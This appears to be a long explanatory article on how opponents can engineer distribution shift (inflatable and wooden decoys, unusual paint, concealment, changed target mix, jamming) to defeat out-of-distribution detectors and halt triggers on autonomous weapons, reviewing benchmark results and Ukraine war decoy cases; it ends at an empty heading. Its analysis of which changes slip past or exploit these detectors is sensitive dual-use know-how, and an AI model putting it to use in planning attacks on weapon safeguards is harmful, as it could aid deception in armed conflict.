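# Enemy-made distribution shift: decoys, camouflage and countermeasures against out-of-distribution detectors

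## Distribution shift by nature and by design

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Models make more errors under distribution shift. Natural shift, which nobody designs, happens all the time, for example when snow falls, someone replaces the camera, or a new type of vehicle appears on the road. Engineered shift is shift that an opponent causes in order to make a system fail. In war, an army that expects the other side's drones to use machine vision can repaint its trucks, cover them, or park inflatable copies in a nearby field.

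One proposed safeguard is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a rule that scores how closely an input resembles the training data and flags the input when the score falls below a threshold. An input that passes counts as in-distribution. On a weapon, a flag could pause the attack until a person reviews it. Researchers validate these detectors mostly on natural shift, and it is far from obvious that good results there would hold against an enemy who wants the detector to fail. There is little direct evidence either way. The war in Ukraine has produced plenty of engineered shift, but no public record has surfaced of an OOD detector's scores on it, so how a detector would have reacted can only be inferred.

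The 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), already listed "jamming, spoofing, decoys" among the possible causes of failure. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, wrote that autonomous systems need field data aligned with the data used to develop and test them, and that the adversarial nature of conflict makes this difficult.

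### What a target classifier learns

A target classifier is a model that finds or names possible targets in sensor data such as video, thermal images or radar. Engineers train it on many examples labelled "tank", "truck" and so on, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives the right labels. To classify an image, the model turns it into a list of numbers, called features, and picks the class from those.

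Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier has no reason to learn anything beyond what separates its own classes. A model trained only on trucks and cars may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars. Similarly, a classifier that separates tanks from trucks by the long barrel could mistake a shed with a pipe sticking out of it for a tank, because nothing in its training required it to learn what a shed is.

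### Covariate, semantic and label shift

The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the absence of shift as having the same joint distribution P(x, y) in training and in use, where x is the input and y is the true class of the object in it. The distribution can change in several ways that call for different defences.

In covariate shift, the kinds of object stay the same but their appearance changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes this as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. A tank under snow is still a tank, but a classifier trained on summer footage may no longer recognise it. Semantic shift introduces objects that belong to none of the training classes, such as a vehicle the enemy fields for the first time, so any label the classifier gives them is wrong.

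Label shift is a change in how common each kind of object is, p(y), while the appearance of each kind, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of tanks and mistakes 5% of trucks for tanks. Among 100 tanks and 100 trucks, it reports 100 tanks, 5 of which are trucks. If the enemy sends 1,900 trucks with the same 100 tanks, the classifier reports 190 tanks, 95 of which are trucks. Half of its tank reports are now wrong, although the trucks look the same as they did in training.

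The literature uses "label shift" inconsistently. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for the arrival of new classes. Hodge and colleagues also illustrate label shift with a new class, although their formula describes a change in the mix of classes. The formula is the better guide, since a changed mix and a new class are very different problems for a detector. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) excludes label shift from its tests on the ground that it does not alter the support or geometry of the inputs. A detector that examines one image at a time therefore cannot detect a changed mix. Software that keeps count over days might detect it, and Hodge and colleagues call for monitoring aggregate changes as well as single inputs.

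Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. *COOkeD* (2025) limits the task to catching new classes and treats inputs with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because the classifier should cope with them. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) includes changed appearance in what should be flagged, for example when a system trained by day is used at night. The disagreement is awkward for a weapon because, under the narrower rule, a detector should not flag a repainted truck even if the classifier no longer recognises it.

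### From a score to a halt

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) defines a detector by a scoring function s and a threshold τ. An input x is in-distribution if s(x) ≥ τ, and OOD otherwise. The hard part is choosing s. A common choice is the classifier's highest class probability, on the assumption that an unfamiliar object leaves the model unsure. Another is how close the input's features are to those of the training data. Both are limited by what the classifier learned. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, a distance-based detector did barely better than chance, because the features for cats and dogs overlapped.

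In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), researchers from the US Navy and Air Force, trained networks to identify ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise. Their detector measured how far a new image's features were from those of the nearest reference image, and flagged the image if that distance exceeded a threshold set so that only about 1% of the reference images would exceed it. It flagged every photograph of an ordinary object and every image of pure noise. The team also tested it on real radar images of two of the same targets, taken from an elevation of about 30 degrees, compared with about 15 for the training images. Across the four networks that the team examined closely, the detector flagged between 82% and 96% of these real radar images.

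However, the flags were a poor guide to whether the classifier had identified the target correctly. The network with the most flags on the steep-angle images also had the best accuracy, 81%, while another had nearly as many flags and an accuracy of 26%. On simulated images without the noise, all four networks identified at least 91% of targets correctly, yet the detector still flagged between 48% and 92% of the images. The steep-angle set held only 114 images, so its exact percentages deserve little weight, but the larger sets also show that unfamiliar images are not necessarily misclassified. Hodge and colleagues make the same point about safety, since a system can meet something unknown and handle it well.

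Two numbers summarise a detector's performance, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses both in the standard way. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random in-distribution input above a random OOD one. If each pair contains an image of a tank type from the training classes and an image of a vehicle absent from the training data, an AUROC of 90% means that the tank gets the higher score in nine pairs out of ten. A value of 50% is no better than guessing, and below 50% the detector usually scores the new vehicle as more familiar than the tank.

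FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Suppose testers have 1,000 images of known tanks and set the threshold so that 950 pass. If 60 out of 200 images of an unknown fuel tanker also pass, FPR95 is 30%. At this threshold, the detector wrongly flags the other 50 images of known tanks.

On a weapon, an OOD detector's flag can serve as a halt trigger, which stops an autonomous engagement until a human authorises it again. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that a weapon unable to keep an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". An OOD detector could be used to meet this requirement, but that is an interpretation, since the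 clause doesn't specify a mechanism. The directive may also change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports a White House order to review and update it within 90 days.

### The average and the worst case

Let m(s) be a detector's miss rate on shift s, meaning the share of shifted inputs that it accepts as familiar. A benchmark contains a fixed set of shifts, s₁ to sₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, and it reports

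average = w₁·m(s₁) + w₂·m(s₂) + … + wₙ·m(sₙ).

An enemy has a set A of changes that it can afford, and picks from it. The number that matters to the weapon's owner is then

worst case = the largest m(s) for any s in A.

Suppose a benchmark has ten equally common changes, and a detector misses nine of them 10% of the time and the tenth 90% of the time. Its average miss rate is (9 × 10% + 90%) / 10 = 18%, which many engineers would accept. If the enemy uses only the tenth change, the miss rate rises to 90%.

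The average is a sensible figure to report for natural shift, because fog doesn't become more common when a detector handles it badly. If the tenth change accounts for only 1% of cases in nature, the average drops to 10.8%, which is a real improvement for a delivery robot. The lower figure is no use against an enemy, who can choose how often that change occurs.

The average miss rate also puts only a loose limit on the worst case. A detector that misses 5% of inputs on average across ten equally weighted shifts could miss 50% on one of them and none on the rest. With twenty shifts, it could miss every input on one. Adding easy shifts to a benchmark therefore lowers the average without improving the detector on the hard ones.

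There is decent evidence that a detector's performance varies a lot from one shift to the next. In *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested three well-known detectors on photographs of faces at changing ages, book reviews from later years, and hand X-rays at changing brightness, all without new classes. All three detectors caught the altered X-rays. On the faces, the two detectors based on the classifier's confidence worked and the one based on distance failed, because the faces drifted into the gap between two classes, where confidence fell but the distance to the training data stayed small. On the reviews, the distance-based detector worked and the confidence-based ones scored an AUROC below 50%, because the reviews drifted away from both classes and the classifier grew more confident as they did. A changed training method fixed this for all three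 datasets, which is encouraging, though the result covers only shifts that the team had already studied. More recently, Li and colleagues found that the features best suited to detecting one set of OOD images made detection of other sets worse, so nobody can pick the right features without knowing the shift in advance.

A benchmark can still help a military tester if it publishes a separate score for each shift, because the tester can then look up the worst score and ignore the average. This works as long as the enemy's options resemble shifts the benchmark tests, but the set A may well contain changes that no benchmark includes.

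Limits on what the enemy can afford help the defender. If the tenth change costs more than the vehicles it would save, it drops out of A, and the worst case in the example falls to 10%. The enemy must also find the tenth change. An opponent who knows the defence can target its weak spot directly, and an attack designed with that knowledge is called an adaptive attack. Lorenz and colleagues observe that attackers consistently adapt to specific defences. An opponent without that knowledge can try changes in the field and keep those that work. The countermeasure cycle is the time from one side's new measure to the other side's working answer, and a test result holds only for as long as that cycle lasts. Testers can use laboratory attacks to search for the worst case beforehand, and for some narrow classes of change they can prove a bound on it.

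### What an enemy can aim for

The miss rate covers only attempts to beat the system by keeping the detector from going off, and some enemies would much prefer to trigger it.

A decoy is a false target made to look familiar. A good one carries the features that the classifier uses, so the classifier labels it a tank and the detector, which works from the same features, is unlikely to flag it. Hodge and colleagues call the underlying problem a feature gap, in which two things differ completely in meaning but share texture and shape. A rubber tank and a steel one, which have almost nothing in common to a human, may be nearly the same input in a small, grainy image.

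An enemy can also make a real target look unfamiliar, for example with odd paint on a truck. The classifier may then mislabel the truck or drop it. Or it may label the truck correctly while the detector flags the strange appearance, much as happened with the radar images from the steep angle. The enemy here wants to maximise the flag rate on real targets, and a more sensitive detector makes that easier.

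Concealment hides a real target in the background. If the classifier never marks an object, a detector that scores marked objects has nothing to score. A detector that scores the whole scene might still react to an odd patch, but a cover that blends in well makes the scene look like the ordinary fields in the training data.

The enemy can also cause distribution shift in two ways that don't change how objects look. It can deliberately alter the mix of targets, which is label shift. The trucks in the earlier example needed no disguise. It can also attack the signals a weapon depends on, such as satellite navigation and the radio link. The camera image stays normal, so an image-based detector raises no alarm while the weapon is in the wrong place. Jamming also directly weakens the halt trigger, because the weapon cannot request human authorisation without a link to the human. It then gives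 up or carries on, depending on what its designers chose for that case.

The effect of the trigger depends on what is actually in front of the weapon.

| Object in view | Detector silent | Detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | The attack proceeds as intended | The attack stops, and the target is safe until a human answers |
| Decoy, civilian vehicle or other wrong object | The wrong attack proceeds | The attack stops, and a human can call it off |

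In civilian use, a false alarm is mostly a nuisance. A driverless car that slows down for a strange road sign loses a minute, and nobody benefits from the delay. On a battlefield, an enemy truck can survive if its strange appearance makes a weapon stop its attack. Safety engineers usually treat stopping as the safe failure. It is still safe for bystanders, but it gives the enemy a reason to make the weapon stop.

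An enemy with both paint and decoys benefits whether the threshold τ is high or low. Raising τ produces more flags, which prevent more wrong attacks but also protect more real targets that look odd. Lowering it lets the weapon attack the oddly painted trucks, but also more of the decoys. The enemy can shift its effort to paint or decoys, depending on which the current setting handles worse.

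## OpenOOD: how detectors are validated on natural shift

OpenOOD is a public benchmark, meaning a fixed collection of test images with software that scores every detector on them in the same way. Researchers had previously picked their own test images, which made results hard to compare across papers. *OpenOOD* (2022) introduced the benchmark, and *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to larger image collections and about 40 methods. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) still uses OpenOOD's division of the test sets.

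### The test procedure

OpenOOD's largest test starts from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes such as ostrich and ice cream. A classifier learns from 1.2 million of these photographs, and another 45,000 serve as in-distribution test images. The OOD images come from other collections whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet-1K's. The detector gives every test image a score, and OpenOOD uses the scores to measure how well the detector separated the two groups.

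Zhang and colleagues sort the OOD sets into near-OOD, which is hard to tell from the familiar images, and far-OOD, which is easier. In a smaller test with ten familiar classes, they sorted by content, so near-OOD contains other objects, such as bottles, and far-OOD contains things like digits and textures. This was not practical with ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they put the sets that existing detectors did worse on in the near group. The gap between near and far scores on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the sets were sorted.

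Many detectors have settings to tune, and some earlier researchers tuned them on the test images, which inflates the results. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD images for tuning, which share no classes with the test images. This still gives developers a sample of unfamiliar images, which an army preparing for an enemy's next decoy may not have. For ImageNet, the sample comes from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets.

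The main measure is AUROC. Zhang and colleagues reverse FPR95 by treating OOD images as the positive class, so it gives the share of familiar images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD ones. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, so it is safer for comparing papers.

### How detectors compute a score

Before a classifier names an object, it produces a number for each class, called a logit. Let f_c(x) be the logit for class c on image x. The oldest common detector, maximum softmax probability (MSP), converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one and takes the largest:

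s(x) = max over c of exp(f_c(x)) / [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_n(x))].

The energy detector uses the same logits but skips the conversion:

s(x) = log [exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_n(x))].

(Papers usually define energy with a minus sign, but here a higher score means more familiar.) Suppose a classifier for tanks, trucks and cars gives one image the logits 10, 2 and 1, and another 4, −4 and −5. The second image has weaker evidence for every class, but the gaps between the classes are identical, so MSP is 99.95% for both images. The energy scores are about 10 and 4, so the energy detector rates the second image as much less familiar.

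The other two families work with the features z, which the classifier computes just before the logits. A Mahalanobis detector calculates the average features μ_c of each training class, and a matrix S that records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The score is

s(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

which is the distance to the closest class average, with a minus sign so that closer means more familiar. S⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in a feature that rarely varies. If one feature typically varies by 3 units and another, independently, by 0.5, an image that is 2 units off adds about 0.4 to the distance in the first case and 16 in the second.

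A nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) scales all feature lists to length one and compares the new image with individual training images instead of class averages:

s(x) = −(distance from z to its k-th nearest training image).

Rainey and colleagues used KNN on their radar images. KNN does not assume that the features of each class cluster around a single average, but it has to store the features of the reference images. Zhang and colleagues found that KNN and several other methods took far longer to run than MSP, which adds almost no computation beyond running the classifier. The extra running time could matter on a small drone.

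### What the scores look like

Zhang and colleagues ran these detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The table shows each detector's AUROC on the ImageNet-1K test and also includes ASH, which alters the features before computing an energy-style score.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.4% | 74.3% |
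| KNN | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

A detector's score depends on the classifier it is used with, so ASH's strong results here may not carry over to another one. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results on the same five OOD sets with a different classifier, Swin-T. ASH's average AUROC there is 45%, which is worse than guessing, while MSP's is 82%. Zhang and colleagues had already found that ASH did much worse on this type of network and that no method won on every benchmark. A weapon maker who replaces the classifier therefore has to test the detector again.

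Newer methods are better but still have trouble with hard cases. On Swin-T, the detector proposed in *Vendi Novelty Scores* has an average false-positive rate of 39%, compared with 58% for MSP. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images together with text, and reaches an AUROC of 97% on photographs of textures but 84% on NINCO, a hand-picked near-OOD set.

The newest and least favorable results come from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026). They searched for unfamiliar objects in ImageNet's own test images. Another team had already found 2,597 of these images that it could not assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators confidently identified 655 of the 2,597 as something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labeled an electric ray. The people who checked the original collection had accepted all of these images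 as members of a known class.

Rozumnyi and colleagues then tried 21 detectors on a strong recent classifier, EVA02-L, and reported the best detector for each test set. FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted, was 1% on photographs of plants, 17% on NINCO and 65% on the 655 images. No combination of model and detector they tried got below 51% on the 655 images. These figures somewhat understate the error an operator would see, because the best detector for each set was picked after the results were known, and an operator has to choose one beforehand.

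### ImageNet-OOD: changed looks against new objects

In most OOD test sets, a photograph from another collection may show a new kind of object, but it may also differ in framing, lighting or resolution, and a detector can score well by responding only to those other differences. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to separate the new objects from the other differences in *ImageNet-OOD*.

They took new objects from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-1K comes from, so that the photographs would be of the same general kind. They removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one. They also removed all living things, because the labels for living things were inconsistent. They spent 20 hours picking out classes that a person could tell apart from the known ones, which excluded pairs like viola and violin. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

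They paired these new objects with known objects in four forms: ordinary photographs, photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, artistic renditions, and sketches. The table gives AUROC averaged over 13 networks. Known objects count as in-distribution in all four forms.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Artistic renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
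| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| KNN | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

All nine detectors in the study fell below 50% when tested with renditions and sketches. KNN scored an ordinary photograph of a new kind of object as more familiar than a sketch of a known object about 74% of the time.

Yang and colleagues tested whether detectors flag renditions, such as sketches, more readily than new objects simply because renditions are further from the training photographs. They measured visual distance with a separate network and compared renditions and new objects at similar distances. Three newer detectors, energy among them, still flagged the renditions more readily. The team also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights. The detectors still rated blurred images as unusual and noisy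 ones as normal, while their performance on new objects was close to chance, so some of the response to appearance evidently does not depend on what the classifier learned.

The study also cast doubt on some of the field's apparent progress. ASH's AUROC was 5.5 points higher than MSP's on an older test set but 0.3 points lower on ImageNet-OOD.

Later work mostly supports the main finding. When Zhang and colleagues counted known objects with a changed appearance as familiar, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10% for most methods, and MSP's fell from 76% to 61%. In the radar experiments, Rainey and colleagues' detector flagged a larger share of the clean simulated images than of the real images taken from the usual angle, although the classifiers did better on the simulated ones.

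EVA02-L's best detector reached an AUROC of 96% on ImageNet-OOD, far above the 80% or so in 2023, but EVA02-L had already trained on ImageNet-21K, so these objects were hardly new to it. The result also doesn't measure how well detectors handle known objects with changed looks. Rozumnyi and colleagues caution that ImageNet-OOD may still differ in appearance from ImageNet-1K in ways that a detector can exploit. If so, detectors are even worse at noticing new objects than the 2023 figures suggest.

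Whether flagging a sketch is a mistake depends on what a detector is for. Some researchers want a detector to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong, such as a sketch of a dog that the classifier calls a lamp. Yang and colleagues also scored the detectors by that rule. MSP then reached 77% on the comparison with sketches, KNN stayed at 47%, and no newer detector beat MSP on any of the five comparisons. This is arguably the better rule for a weapon, because a flag is useful when the classifier has mistaken a truck for something else, but not when it still recognises the truck.

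### Repainted trucks and good replicas

Repainting a truck changes the appearance of a known object, while an inflatable tank is a new kind of object that looks familiar. The ImageNet-OOD results therefore suggest that detectors of these four families will flag a repainted truck more readily than a good replica.

This is probably because of how the scores are calculated. If a replica has nearly the same features as a real tank, those features are close to the tank average and to those of individual tank images. The replica also gets a high logit for "tank", so all four scores are high. Unusual paint can move a truck's features away from those of the training trucks without moving them towards any other class.

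This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues tested neither painted vehicles nor replicas, and it is stronger for some cases than for others. Turning a photograph into a sketch changes an image much more than painting a vehicle does. The corrupted photographs may be a fairer comparison. On those, MSP and energy stayed slightly above 50%, so the order might not reverse with modest paint and one of those detectors. Replicas, however, are built to resemble something else, unlike the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. The 655 images from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* are a closer match because people had already mistaken them for known classes. Every system tested accepted at least half of them.

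Small changes to an image can also affect detectors. Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, and the classifier remained 98% confident in the right answer. The energy detector rated the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new objects, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 84%. For another newer detector, the figure dropped to 62%. This is only one image, but a truck also grows larger in a drone's camera image whenever the drone flies towards it to attack.

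The prediction could be tested with a few hundred images of painted trucks and replicas. It would be wrong for any detector that reliably gave the trucks higher scores. Varied training data might produce that result. Zhang and colleagues found that training on artificially altered copies of the photographs raised one detector's near-OOD AUROC from 61% to 70% when known objects with a changed appearance counted as familiar. An army that trains on many paint schemes should likewise get fewer flags on painted trucks, but it would not get more flags on replicas.

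When a detector flags an input, its score is little help in identifying the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested several detectors on altered versions of familiar images and on new subjects such as butterflies. The detectors separated both from ordinary familiar images quite well. But accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers used the scores to identify the kind of shift, because the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily.

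The paper also proves that this limit applies to any detector that gives each image a single score. Many different images can share a score, so one can make some of them more common and others rarer without changing how often each score occurs. Two different shifts can therefore produce the same distribution of scores as each other and as familiar data. The proof shows that such shifts exist, but not that an enemy could build one out of paint and rubber. Still, a person who receives a flag and a low score can't tell from the score whether the weapon has detected an oddly painted truck or a kind of vehicle that wasn't in its training data. The paper's alternative uses an image-generating model to produce several measurements per image, and in its tests these identified the kind of shift much better.

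### COCO-O: when a toy counts as the real thing

A classifier labels a whole image, but a drone first has to find the objects in it. This is done by an object detector, which is different from an OOD detector. *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how well object detectors cope with natural shift. It used 6,782 images from the internet with the same 80 kinds of object as COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The new images show the objects in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches and handmade models.

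Faster R-CNN, a common object detector, scored 55.7% lower on naturally shifted images than on ordinary COCO photographs. Its score, which measures how well a model finds, labels and outlines objects, fell from 37.4 to 25.1 in rain, snow and fog and to 9.8 on sketches. The study did not test whether an OOD detector would have flagged these failures to find or name objects.

The handmade images include toys and sculptures, which COCO-O counts as the real object, so a model loses points if it does not recognise a toy car as a car. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can recognise the general shape of a car, but on a battlefield it rewards the wrong answer. Replacing one component of Faster R-CNN with a more modern one raised its score on handmade objects from 16.3 to 24.0, which Mao and colleagues count as better robustness. A model that is more robust in this sense could be easier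 to fool with a replica, though it would probably also be better at recognising a repainted truck.

### Test images without an opponent

OpenOOD gives good evidence that detectors can notice many kinds of unfamiliar photograph, especially when the subject is very different from the training classes, which is useful to someone who runs a wildlife camera or a delivery robot. The test images come from collections that people made for other purposes or selected because the classes did not overlap with the training classes. None shows an object that someone built and then revised in response to the detector's score. Zhang and colleagues warn that adversarial attacks can easily compromise existing detectors.

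ImageNet-O, introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), comes closest among the ImageNet test sets to simulating an opponent. The researchers searched the larger ImageNet collection for objects outside the 1,000 classes, kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently mislabelled, and picked 2,000 clear photographs from them. Another network that had played no part in the selection did little better than chance at detecting them. An opponent might therefore not need access to the exact model in a weapon to find objects that get past its detector.

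But Hendrycks and colleagues could only choose among existing photographs, and they chose once. EVA02-L with a recent detector now accepts 18% of the set. Part of this improvement may be real, although Hendrycks and colleagues warned that the set becomes trivial for a model trained on the full ImageNet, as EVA02-L was. A live opponent would search again for images that the new detector accepts.

In *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) merge the scores of several detectors so that one detector's blind spot matters less. They also compare the scores of a batch of images with those of a reference batch, because they consider single images poorly suited to detecting a distribution shift. An enemy would then have to get past several scores at once, which is presumably harder, but they didn't test against an opponent either.

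Knowing the shift in advance makes a much larger difference. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that trains on examples of unfamiliar images. On one of the smaller benchmarks, it had the best near-OOD score, 88% against 80% for MSP, because its training examples resembled one of the test sets. Several methods without such training did better on far-OOD images, which did not resemble the training examples.

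Rozumnyi and colleagues found something similar with models that compare an image with written labels. These models can flag an image that matches the name of an unfamiliar object better than the name of any known class. Their best model accepted 51% of the 655 images when it used likely names written by a language model, and 6% when it used the correct names. An army would need a comparable list of what the enemy has built, and would have to update it whenever a new decoy appeared.

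## Inflatable decoys: false targets that look familiar

Both armies in Ukraine use fake equipment. Some Ukrainian units make crude decoys from junk or derelict vehicles, small workshops make better ones, and foreign firms sell some of the most convincing inflatables, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16*. One of these firms, Inflatech, produces up to 50 inflatable tanks, launchers, trucks and aircraft a month. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are being used on battlefields in Ukraine* reports that they sell for up to $100,000 each and that four soldiers can set one up in ten minutes. Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, says conventional decoys cost €30,000 to €150,000.

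Russia has inflatables too. Sandboxx's *Inflatable tanks and artillery* describes Ukrainian drone footage of what look like Russian T-72 tanks in a field, lightly covered with branches, but closer inspection shows puffy, rounded edges on the turrets and hulls. According to Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, a Russian video shows a drone homing in on a Ukrainian inflatable copy of an M270 rocket launcher, made by Viktor Talanov, a designer who used to make bouncy castles.

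These decoys all sit on the ground and imitate a particular piece of equipment. (Decoy drones work mostly by changing the mix of targets, which is a different problem.)

### Wooden launchers and cruise missiles

On 30 August 2022, the Washington Post reported that Ukraine was using wooden replicas of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, to attract Russian cruise missiles (The Kyiv Independent, 2022; full report in the Press Herald). Russian drones spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired the missiles. A senior Ukrainian official told the Post that the replicas had drawn at least ten Kalibr missiles in a few weeks, and that Ukraine had then expanded production.

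The figure of ten comes from that one official, who spoke anonymously and whose side benefits from the story. It has some indirect support. The Post's reporters reviewed photographs of the replicas, and a US diplomat told them that Russia had claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The Pentagon had sent 16 and said it could account for all of them. Russia could have made such claims because its crews were hitting decoys or because it was exaggerating its successes.

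Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot air defence systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, but Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots to defend itself. Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison, two US air defence officers writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, similarly attribute this discrepancy to decoys. That is plausible, although the same doubt about Russian claims applies.

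### The strike at Kanatove

On 26 January 2026, a Russian drone hit a full-size replica of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield in central Ukraine, about 125 miles (200 km) from the front. SOFX's *Russia’s Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) identifies the drone as a BM-35, which destroys itself on impact, and its operator as the Russian unit Rubicon.

The BM-35 reportedly had a Starlink satellite link, which lets operators steer it in real time over long distances (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16, Video*, 2026). A person therefore probably watched its video feed and guided it to the target. The accounts from SOFX, Euromaidan Press and UNITED24 Media don't mention any target-recognition software.

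The video was circulating by 29 January, and some Russians celebrated the loss of an F-16. Analysts soon noticed that the wings drooped and that the air intake was angular, unlike the rounded intake of a real F-16. The model-kit maker Eduard also pointed out the yellowed canopy in a caption. Rubicon itself had described the target in its post as "a mock-up of an F-16ADV fighter jet" for training technicians.

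Reports differ on what the drone hit. Euromaidan Press thought the replica was rubber or wood, and UNITED24 Media called it inflatable in its headline. A post on X, which SOFX reproduced, attributed the replica to Apate, a Ukrainian volunteer group that builds plywood decoys, and rejected Rubicon's account that it was a training aid. Others wondered whether it was a real but unflyable aircraft, since the United States has supplied Ukraine with several old F-16 airframes.

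The replica may not have fooled anyone. Rubicon may have believed it was attacking a fighter, noticed the mistake in the footage and then presented the strike as favorably as it could. Or it may have known the target was a replica and struck anyway, perhaps to show how far its drones could reach. The post is compatible with both explanations. Many retellings assume the first, which seems likelier given the length of the flight, but no public evidence shows what the operator thought before the impact.

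The drone was cheap too. Charter97 (2026) values it at thousands of dollars, probably less than a commercial inflatable costs. None of the accounts gives a price for the replica. If a $5,000 drone destroys a $50,000 decoy, the decoy's owner loses money on the exchange, a loss that is worthwhile only if the drone would otherwise have hit something more valuable. Wooden launchers that attract cruise missiles are surely better value, though the Post gave no prices for those either.

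The most telling clue may have been outside the video. According to Charter97, the Ukrainian air force had not used Kanatove since a Russian missile strike in July 2022. Someone with a list of active airfields would have had good reason to doubt that a valuable fighter was parked there in the open. An OOD detector that scores the camera image has no access to such a list.

Another Russian attack shows this limit even more clearly. A BM-35 attacked two Su-27 fighters at Myrhorod that, Eduard reports, were decommissioned and had no engines. They were poor targets, but a classifier that labelled them "Su-27" would have been correct, as would a detector that classed them as familiar. Better image analysis could not have identified them as poor targets unless the missing engines left some visible trace.

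### Why a detector may stay silent

The benchmark results suggest that detectors will accept good replicas more readily than repainted trucks. We can be more exact about the nearest-neighbour detector (KNN), which scores an object by its distance from the k-th nearest training image.

Suppose the detector accepts distances up to 0.50. A real launcher's features lie 0.30 from the k-th nearest training image, and a replica's features lie 0.10 from the real launcher's. At least k training images are within 0.30 of the real launcher, so the same images are within 0.40 of the replica. The replica's distance is therefore at most 0.40, and the detector accepts it. If s is the detector's score and δ is the distance between the features of the replica and those of the real object, then

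s(replica) ≥ s(real object) − δ.

A better copy has a smaller δ, so its score can't fall as far below the real object's. Tightening the threshold doesn't help much. The replica in the example lies between 0.20 and 0.40 from its k-th nearest training image. To catch it, the detector would need a limit below that distance, and it would then also flag every real launcher beyond the limit. The scores of the MSP, energy and Mahalanobis detectors also change gradually with the features, so similar reasoning applies to them, with different numbers.

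Real vehicles also look very different from one another on a battlefield. They get muddy, and both armies put nets over roads and protective cages around tanks. If engineers set the threshold so that 95% of such vehicles pass, the detector has to accept a wide range of appearances, which may include that of a mediocre replica.

Low-resolution video can also hide the differences a detector needs to tell a decoy from a real tank. Alexander and Burlison explain that jamming and air defences have pushed both sides towards cheap drones with this kind of video. If each pixel covers 20 cm of ground, the hull of a T-72 is only about 35 pixels long, and a 5 cm seam in an inflatable will barely show.

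All of this depends on δ being small, and nobody has published a measurement of δ for a real decoy. Makers design decoys to look right to people and to match a vehicle's signature on other sensors, but they don't normally know which features a particular classifier uses. *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition* (2022), a conference presentation, explains that the features that make an object stand out to a person do not carry over to AI systems, whose features depend on their training data and are obscure.

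The mismatch could help either side. If a classifier has learned something about how light falls on steel that people overlook, a rubber tank that convinces people would register as unfamiliar. But a classifier that relies mainly on a long barrel and a boxy outline could mistake a crude wooden tank for a familiar target, even if no soldier would.

### People fooled, classifiers untested

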